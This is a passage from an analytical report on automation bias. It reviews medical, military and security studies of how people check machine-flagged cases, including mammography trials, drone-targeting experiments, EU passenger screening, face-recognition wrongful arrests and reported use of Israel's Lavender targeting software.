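These differences are very large, but they are not rates of missed cancers in a clinic, because a rating can be wrong by a single step on the scale. The percentages also compare different sets of mammograms, and some of those given wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the system was simulated and cautions against generalising the figures directly to practice.

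Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI system had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. In a Milan study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

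Those studies mostly concern errors of commission. Taib, Partridge and colleagues also measured errors of omission in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers the system missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged. Readers' median detection rate for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it.

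The system's false alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly flagged women when working alone and 39% with the system. Low scores on the display may have reassured them. The system marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100, and in one published example of a healthy breast the scores were 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall that woman before they saw the scores, and only two did afterwards.

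Eye tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the system had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change is small beside the fall of 32 percentage points in detection, so the readers probably looked at many of the cancers they missed and judged them harmless because the system hadn't flagged them. If so, making reviewers look at every part of a file would not be enough to prevent omissions.

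### How often advice spoils a correct judgement

Test sets full of machine errors show that the bias exists, but they exaggerate how often it matters. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system with its natural mistakes. They asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for a genetic test. In 560 assessments with the system's help, experts moved their estimate to the system's side of the cut-off 67 times. They abandoned a correct judgement in 38 of these cases (the 7% of all assessments reported earlier) and corrected a wrong one in 29.

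By that measure, following the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12. Average error can fall while decisions near a cut-off get worse, and a targeting decision, like the genetic test, depends on a cut-off.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Dratsch and colleagues reported results for right and wrong suggestions separately, so their figures have a different base. The 7% may also include ordinary inconsistency. The experts gave their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, and some would have changed their answers on a second look without any advice. A group that judged the images twice without the system would have shown how many.

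In a statistical model of the final estimates, an expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the machine's had 0.44. Psychologists call this pull towards a number "anchoring". More experienced experts relied on the machine less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and their average confidence was higher with the machine than without. An analyst's confidence in her approvals is therefore weak evidence that she checked them.

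### Military experiments

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, with advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make analysts trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

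In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then saw the advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

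The researchers measured the bias on the easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the matched public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The advice was correct in about half of all these trials, so participants could not make this mistake in that half. For trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

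Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did have a stronger background in AI, but that background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The two groups also weren't formed at random. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers, mostly men, from one country. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common.

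The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice, so they may follow it without any special trust in machines. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but only roughly, because each score was based on just five aircraft. The result is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did, but weak evidence that training in AI was the reason. Practice at identifying aircraft may explain as much of the difference. A trial that assigned some cadets to the training and others to a later course would separate the two effects.

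The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence. That is reasonable if such descriptions are true, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that oversells its system could mislead well-trained analysts in the same way.

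Participants deferred far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments simulated a drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it could be wrong.

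| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanlike body made little difference. When the machine disagreed with them, online participants changed their answers 65.1% of the time if it was a plain machine replying in a text box, and 67.9% of the time if it was an animated humanoid. They were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they showed some reluctance to kill. They also changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they had not entirely given up their own judgement.

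The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real target identification. Participants also had little to rely on except the robot's suggestion. They had seen the symbol for less than a second, their average confidence was about 55 out of 100, and they could not check anything. They could not know that the robot was guessing.

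The two military tasks probably gave such different results largely because only one let people check the machine's suggestion. Cadets in the West Point study could check whether the aircraft's features matched a printed guide, whereas Holbrook's volunteers could no longer see the drone symbol. (The percentages also have different bases, since Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements.) An analyst looking at a clear new image of a missile launcher is closer to the cadets, while one who must decide from phone records whether a driver is a fighter is closer to the volunteers, although she can still consult the records.

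### How far the military results carry over

Participants in both military tasks gave an answer before they saw the advice. Researchers have proposed this order as a way to reduce automation bias, so the results may understate the bias in an analyst who sees the machine's score first. That analyst may never form a separate view, and so may miss a disagreement that someone who had already answered would notice.

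Wrong advice was also common. About half of the West Point advice was wrong, and Holbrook's robot was no better than chance. Participants who noticed had good reason to grow suspicious, whereas an analyst whose machine is right nine times in ten has reason to relax. Participants in the military experiments completed only ten or twelve trials and had no backlog of hundreds of files, so they had too little time to develop either habit fully or to get bored.

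The West Point study could not test for omissions, where people miss something because an expected alert didn't come, because participants gave only one answer in the trials without advice. The mammography results suggest that this gap matters, since the British readers' detection rate fell most for cancers the machine had failed to identify.

None of these studies covers an analyst whose superiors have told her to approve whatever the machine recommends. Kahn and colleagues note that standing orders could require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the orders, so testing the analyst for bias would not reveal them.

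### Rejecting a machine that is right

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Aversion is therefore dangerous in targeting, because overruling a correct "civilian" label can kill people, just as following a wrong "member" label can.

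The West Point study probably overstates how common aversion is, because its measure counts every trial in which the advice was right and the person did not switch. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, far above the rates of automation bias in both groups. With five easy trials per cadet, and algorithmic advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 cadet trials with such advice. They analysed 516, which is nearly all of them, including those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. About half of the advice was right, so 44.4% of all trials is roughly nine in ten of the trials with right advice. In most of the trials counted as aversion, the cadet had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

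The figure therefore doesn't show that people reject correct advice 45% of the time, or that aversion is more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. To measure aversion, researchers would need to count only the trials in which the person was wrong and the machine was right.

The Swedish mammography study contains better evidence that people can rely on a machine too little, but only if missed cancers and false alarms are treated as equally bad. Its 758 mammograms included 379 with cancer. At the threshold set for it, the AI system alone would have made 133 mistakes. The radiologists made 196 without it and 148 with it, so if every mistake mattered equally, they would have done better to defer completely, and their behaviour looks like aversion. But the system missed 118 cancers,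 compared with 72 for the unaided radiologists. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm would conclude that the radiologists trusted the system too much and would see automation bias instead.

Aversion also depends on what the advice is about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot or a person. Many doubted that the robot understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some were still willing to use it for information. An analyst might likewise refuse to let software decide whether a strike is justified, yet accept its identification of a man as a fighter without checking.

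### When the machine has flagged every file

The machine has already flagged every case in a targeting queue. Its precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, sets the reviewer's expectation that any given case is a true target. That expectation already includes the machine's evidence, so if she treats the flag as a further reason to approve a case, she counts the same evidence twice.

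The formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of how much double counting worsens a reviewer's decisions. Suppose it makes a reviewer act as though the odds of a true nomination were three times what they are. The factor of three is invented, since nobody has measured it. The table compares the resulting rates with those given earlier for the same two reviewers.

| Reviewer's d′ | Precision of the queue | False nominations approved | With double counting |
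|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 8.3% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 2.6 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 2.6 | 90% | 34% | 50% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 90% | 96% | 99.7% |

When true nominations are rare, the reviewer's expectation makes her strict and the flag makes her lenient. On the list of 10,890, the good reviewer would approve about 702 members instead of 571, and about 366 non-members instead of 132. In a queue with 90% precision, both the expectation and the flag push her towards approval. The harm to the reviewer with poor evidence is greatest when half of the nominations are true and her own judgement could still have removed many errors.

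Al-Bazzaz and colleagues come closest to testing the two influences together. The mammograms they used came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In the experiment, half of the women had cancer, and the radiologists had to discover that proportion as they went along. The AI system used a threshold that matched radiologists in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
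|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% |

The radiologists were much readier to give a positive reading on the list full of cancers, and the machine's advice moved them part of the way back towards its own strict threshold. Across the two reading positions, they changed a positive reading to a negative one 168 times and a negative reading to a positive one only six times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer.

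The comparison with ordinary screening is rough, because different radiologists did the original reading and had access to earlier images and medical histories. The session with AI also always came second. Still, the direction of both shifts fits the theory, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect a machine to draw its users towards the balance of errors its designers chose. In their experiment, the machine's strictness worked against the effect of a high share of cancers. In a targeting queue, the machine's answer is "yes" for every case, so the machine would reinforce the effect of a high share of true nominations.

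Researchers have also studied machine suggestions when targets are rare. Patterson and Kunar used a set of images in which 10% contained cancer, and Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare cancers with machine marks. Patterson and Kunar cite that study among the evidence that people miss more cancers when the marks are wrong than when they have no machine. The 2025 paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* similarly summarises such work as showing that a machine reduces the misses caused by rarity when it is accurate and adds to them when it isn't.

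It is unclear whether reviewers adjust to a queue's true precision or to the impression that a machine has selected it. If about 0.4% of screened women have cancer and software removes the least suspicious half, the share with cancer among the rest rises only to 0.8%. In comments to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would behave as though it were much higher. An analyst might make the same mistake with the list of 10,890, where members are about 80 times as common as in the population but make up only one file in twelve.

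None of these experiments reproduces a targeting queue. The studies of face matching with rare mismatches come close, but their machine sometimes answered "mismatch", which warned people about particular pairs. No study has given trained analysts hundreds of files that a machine has already flagged, nearly all correctly, with the score visible from the start and no feedback afterwards on who was a member. Nor has anyone tested whether such an analyst follows a fluent summary written by a language model more readily than a bare score. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that concern plausible but found no direct test of it. The experiments give good reason to expect such an analyst to approve too many of the few false nominations, but they don't show whether she would approve a third of them or nearly all.

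## What happened in medical and security screening

Hospitals, border agencies and police forces have reviewed machine-flagged cases for years, with consequences for the people flagged. Some of their records show how many flags the reviewers rejected. In medicine, the records often also show how many of those decisions were right, because a laboratory later examined a tissue sample or the patient fell ill.

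### Breast screening in Sweden

The most thorough evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, which randomly divided 105,934 women in south-western Sweden into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before turning on the software's marks around suspicious spots.

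*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
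| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that came to light later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group's screening found more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Cancers discovered later were 12% less common in that group, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was large enough to achieve its main aim of ruling out a 20% increase.

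The detection rates need careful interpretation because nobody knows how many women in each group had cancer. Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers found at screening plus those that came to light afterwards, about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Two random groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer came to light later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI screening.

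Some of those cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early, and others might never have caused harm. The evidence is mixed. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to need treatment, did not increase (three in each group). But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

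### What the Swedish radiologists did with the flags

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed the first 80,000 women in the trial and broke down results for the 40,000 in the AI group by risk score. The software also labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations "extra high risk".

| Risk score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
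|---|---|---|---|
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | 189 | 136 |
| 10, others | 2,385 | 227 | 72 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |

If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the machine flagged 2,875 women, or 7.2% of those screened, and 208 of them turned out to have cancer. That is a precision of 7.2%, close to the 8.3% for the army's hypothetical list of 10,890. The radiologists cleared 86% of the flagged women and recalled 416, half of whom had cancer. Their likelihood ratio was therefore at most 13. It was lower if they cleared any women who had cancer, because this calculation counts those women as healthy.

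The radiologists cleared 61% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, although they had instructions to recall every one unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This is good evidence that experienced reviewers can reject most of what a machine flags, even when they can see its score and their instructions favour accepting the flags.

The radiologists also read the images the machine had not flagged, so they could add women to its list as well as remove them. They recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 and found 36 cancers among them, 15% of all the cancers found. Of these women, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump, that the software had no information about.

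The trial's designers deliberately showed radiologists the scores. Citing Evans's experiment in the mammography clinic, they hoped the scores would make radiologists stricter where cancer was rare and readier to recall where it was common. The recall rates were consistent with that effect, but radiologists who never saw a score would also recall more high-scoring women, because more of them have cancer. No group in the trial read the images with the scores hidden, so the trial can't show whether seeing the scores helped.

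MASAI tested one product at one reading centre, where most of the sixteen radiologists were very experienced. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much if they keep hearing that it is safe.

### Alerts that appear after the reader has decided

German clinics tried a design that withholds the software's warning until the radiologist has made a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious spot marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

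Among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, it rated the images of 3,959 (1.5%) suspicious enough to trigger an alert. The alert appeared in 2,233 cases, and radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%). Several radiologists then met to review the accepted cases. The clinics recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers. About 9% of the alerts that appeared therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 38% of those that passed both reviews.

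Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading examinations that set off the alert, 30 seconds on those the software left unlabelled, and 16 seconds on those it labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had labelled normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer, which would then have been missed twice. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

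Clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. This comparison is weaker than the Swedish one because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it mainly for examinations it had already labelled normal, so Eisemann and colleagues corrected for that choice statistically.

### Why earlier software didn't help

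American radiologists had used computer-aided detection for years before these trials. The older software marked suspicious spots. A large study by Lehman and colleagues, described by Patterson and Kunar, found no improvement in screening when radiologists used it. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms and costs rose after clinics adopted the software. Detection of cancers confined to the ducts or lobules rose by 34%, though that increase could be due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not increase.

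A 2003 reading test helps explain this. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the older software. Of these, 31 were from women whose cancers were found only after screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those 31, but it also put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer (82%).

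With the software's marks, the radiologists detected 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. The signal detection measure d′, which reflects how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue, was 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. They had become more willing to recall women, but their ability to identify cancer had not improved. These cancers were unusually hard to detect, so the low d′ doesn't show how well radiologists perform in ordinary screening, but the lack of change fits what Lehman found in practice.

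If software marks 82% of healthy examinations and 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, at best about one in 160 marked examinations contains a cancer, so a radiologist learns almost nothing from a mark. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 examinations with a score of 10, and in more than one in four in the extra-high-risk group. The Swedish software was set to show marks only for scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of examinations, to avoid distracting the radiologists.

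The Swedish clinic also used the scores to decide which images a second radiologist should read, while the older software only added marks to images that someone was reading anyway. The order of work doesn't explain the difference, since users of the older software also normally looked at the image before switching on the marks. The better precision is the most likely explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. The two sets of studies come from different countries and decades, and no trial has compared the old and new software under the same conditions.

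### Reviewers who reject too much

Review can also fail by discarding real cases. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* examines 93,319 chest X-rays from county and township clinics in Yichang, China, where 273 patients had tuberculosis, or about 3 in 1,000. The software flagged 13,515 X-rays, 1.7% of them correctly, and found 229 of the 273 patients. The clinics' radiologists had flagged only 679 X-rays and found 70 of the patients.

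If the clinics had acted only when software and radiologist agreed, they would have followed up 638 patients, 70 of whom had tuberculosis. Precision would have risen from 1.7% to 11%, but review would have removed 159 of the 229 patients with tuberculosis whom the software had flagged. These figures are calculated from past readings, and radiologists who saw the flags might have looked harder or approved more of the false ones.

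A well-tested machine can produce a different queue of cases for review once it is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from British clinics. The software then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed resetting.

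That evaluation also shows how much a detection rate depends on the length of the follow-up. It counted missed cancers that came to light within 39 months, and on that basis the software detected 54% of cancers and the first human reader 44%. The Swedish rates are much higher, probably in part because the trial counted missed cancers over a shorter period.

### Air passengers in the European Union

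Airlines must send the booking records of passengers entering or leaving the EU to a national unit before departure. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with criteria such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug traffickers use. A member of staff must review every match before the unit passes it on, as the European Commission (2020) explains in its assessment of the system's first two years.

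According to the Commission's statistics for 2019, the software matched 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities, so reviewers discarded about four matches in five. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied these percentages to 924 million air passengers, roughly one year's total. On that basis, there would be about 5.5 million matches, and reviewers would discard 4.4 million and pass on 1 million. These figures overstate the number of people, because some of the flights may not have been covered and a frequent flyer counts once for each journey.

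The discarded matches alone come to 0.48% of passengers, nearly five times the error rate in the earlier estimate, which assumed 99.9% accuracy. One cause is that airlines collect the data to sell tickets, and a booking often contains no date of birth, so a passenger who shares a name with a wanted person can match that person's entry. The EDPB notes that manual checks of such matches may be inconclusive, because the reviewer doesn't have the date of birth either.

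Nobody has published the precision of the list after review. A passenger whose record reached the police was not necessarily involved in a crime. The Commission reports that police in some countries tell the units little about what happened next, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. The authorities in one country believed they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases. Staff in the units said they needed this feedback to improve the matching.

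The Commission presented 13 case studies as evidence that the system worked. The EDPB objected that the Commission had not released the details, and that in at least one case the ordinary border check would have caught the wanted man anyway.

In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive but limited how countries may use it. The EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) sets out what the judgment means for human review. A national passenger information unit may pass on a match only if the review finds something that could support a "reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorist offences or serious crime". Passengers must be able to understand how the matching and review criteria work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for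 the decision.

The judgment in effect sets the reviewer's criterion, since she must reject a match unless she has a positive reason to keep it. It can't help her tell true matches from false ones if the record lacks a date of birth. The 2019 figures predate the judgment, so they don't show whether reviewers have since become stricter.

### Police face recognition

Police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers on the street decide whether to stop a person the camera has flagged. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, 10 of them false. If those counts are right, more than 99% of the alerts were correct, even though fewer than one face in 1,000 matched someone on the watchlist.

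Precision was this high despite the low base rate because the false-positive rate was only about 3 in a million. An officer can also check most alerts within minutes by asking for a name and documents, which is evidence the camera didn't have. But the count includes only the false alerts that officers recognised, and it doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

The documented wrongful arrests mostly come from the other use, in which police search a large database for a face from a crime scene. Like the fingerprint search that led to Brandon Mayfield, this search returns the closest matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor had confirmed the match by picking Williams from a set of six photographs. But she had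 seen the theft only on the shop's video, so her confirmation was largely a second look at the evidence the software had used.

Route Fifty describes the more recent case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Face recognition software linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and police arrested her at gunpoint. She spent five months in jail before her release in December 2025. Evidence of where she was at the time of the fraud would have provided an independent test of the match, because it does not depend on her face.

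Human review doesn't prevent harm if the people who act on an alert don't know that reviewers rejected it. In October 2025, a camera system at a Baltimore County high school mistook a bag of crisps in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket for a gun, and police handcuffed and searched him. The school's principal said that the district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal had not realised this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

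These cases show how confirmation can fail, but not how often. No public register lists every face recognition search by American police, so nobody can divide the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport security officers look for something far rarer than cancer. The US Transportation Security Administration reported finding about 6,700 guns at checkpoints in 2024 among roughly 900 million passengers, or about 7 per million. The true base rate is higher because officers missed some guns, but the agency can't count those because it has no way to follow up the bags it cleared.

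Covert tests fill some of that gap, because the testers know what they are carrying. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round.

The results are alarming, but they don't mean that officers miss 95% of the guns in ordinary bags. The testers knew the checkpoints' procedures and tried to get past them, while many travellers caught with guns say they forgot to take them out. The tests also covered body scanners and pat-downs as well as bags, so they can't show how well people read X-ray images. The government kept the details secret, including how the testers hid the items and where the process failed. The reports also didn't include how often officers stopped harmless passengers, which is needed along with the hit rate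 to calculate d′.

The tests do show that a checkpoint can operate for years without its staff knowing how much it misses. Airports also insert images of threats into the X-rays officers screen during normal work, which tests more directly how well the officers read them.

### What the successful programmes have in common

The table brings together the programmes that have figures for both the machine and the reviewers.

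| Programme | Base rate | Share flagged | Flags that survived review | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (score of 10) | 7–8 per 1,000 | 7.2% | 14% | Tissue samples and two years of follow-up |
| German alerts | About 6 per 1,000 | 1.5% | 24% of alerts shown | Tissue samples, but no follow-up yet of rejected alerts |
| Yichang X-rays (calculated) | 3 per 1,000 | 14.5% | 5% | Comparison with the 273 known cases |
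| EU air passengers | Unknown | 0.59% | 19% | Police seldom report back in some countries |

In all four cases, the reviewers rejected most of the flags or would have done so. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show whether the review was good. In Sweden it reflected good judgement, but in Yichang it would have left 159 correctly flagged patients without follow-up. For air passengers, nobody can tell whether the rejections were right.

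Confirmation by an independent test comes closest to separating the good results from the bad ones. In Sweden, a radiologist's approval led to further examinations and, if suspicion remained, a tissue sample, so surgeons did not operate based only on the machine's score and the radiologist's opinion of the same image. An officer in London can ask for documents, whereas the person who confirmed the match in Detroit had only the video.

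Errors do less harm when an action can be reversed, although reversibility doesn't make review more accurate. In MASAI's AI group, 772 of the 1,110 women recalled had no cancer, but most of them faced only some anxious days and a few more tests. If an army struck everyone on an equally precise list, it would attack more than two non-members for every member. Detention falls between these cases, since police could release Lipps but couldn't undo her five months in detention.

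Time per case mattered less, since a quick check can be enough when the image shows what the reviewer needs to know, as in the earlier example of the missile launchers. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or 72 seconds each, and German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal. Both programmes did well at those speeds, but their readers were specialists, many of whom see thousands of mammograms a year. More time would not have helped the contractor in Detroit much, because the video would still have been blurred.

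Feedback was best in Sweden, where the same clinic read the mammograms and examined the women it recalled, so its radiologists could learn whether they had been right. The gain in cancers detected rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned from feedback when to trust the software, though chance could also explain the increase. Staff in some EU passenger units and at airport checkpoints rarely find out what happened to the people they passed on or let through.

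The Swedish clinic also had good reasons to reject false flags. It had to examine every woman it recalled, and it monitored its recall rate. If its radiologists had approved every score of 10, the clinic would have recalled at least 7.2% of women instead of about 2%, and the extra work would have been obvious within weeks. A legal standard requires EU passenger units to reject weak matches. A detective whose search has produced a named suspect has less reason to look for evidence against the match, and may never face the consequences of a mistake.

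This comparison can't prove which feature matters most because the programmes differ in their machines, staff and task difficulty. Breast screening looks best partly because its programmes measure their results so well. Airport screening might be more accurate than the covert tests suggest, and a police force might perform worse than its own count of false alerts indicates.

A strike decision has none of these five features automatically, and a strike that kills can never have the second, because it can't be reversed. An army could provide the other four by requiring evidence from a source the machine didn't use, giving analysts enough time to examine it, telling them afterwards who the target was, and rewarding them for sound rejections. Feedback would be the hardest to arrange, because an army often can't question the people it has struck, whereas a clinic can take a tissue sample from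 a woman it recalls. If the army instead used the list to decide whom to watch or arrest, it could still discover that a man was a taxi driver and let him go.

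## What is known about review in military targeting

Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published how many of the targets on its lists were correctly identified, as a Swedish clinic can count how many of the women it recalled had cancer. Outsiders have to rely on anonymous officers, official statements and leaked findings. These sources disagree about how carefully Israeli analysts checked the people whom software marked in Gaza, but agree more closely about why American missiles hit a school in Iran.

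### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed Lavender, Israeli software that scored residents of Gaza. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in everyone else.

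A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes characteristics that could raise a person's rating in such a machine, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The taxi driver in the invented district might well get a high rating.

The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that an officer cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it turned to software to find them. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, about 1.6% of Gaza's population, and most of them were junior.

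The length of the list depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then returned police officers and civil defence workers.

Abraham doesn't name the officers, and Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Guardian also reported the accounts, but +972 had shared them with it, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

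### What the 10% is a share of

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the software's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

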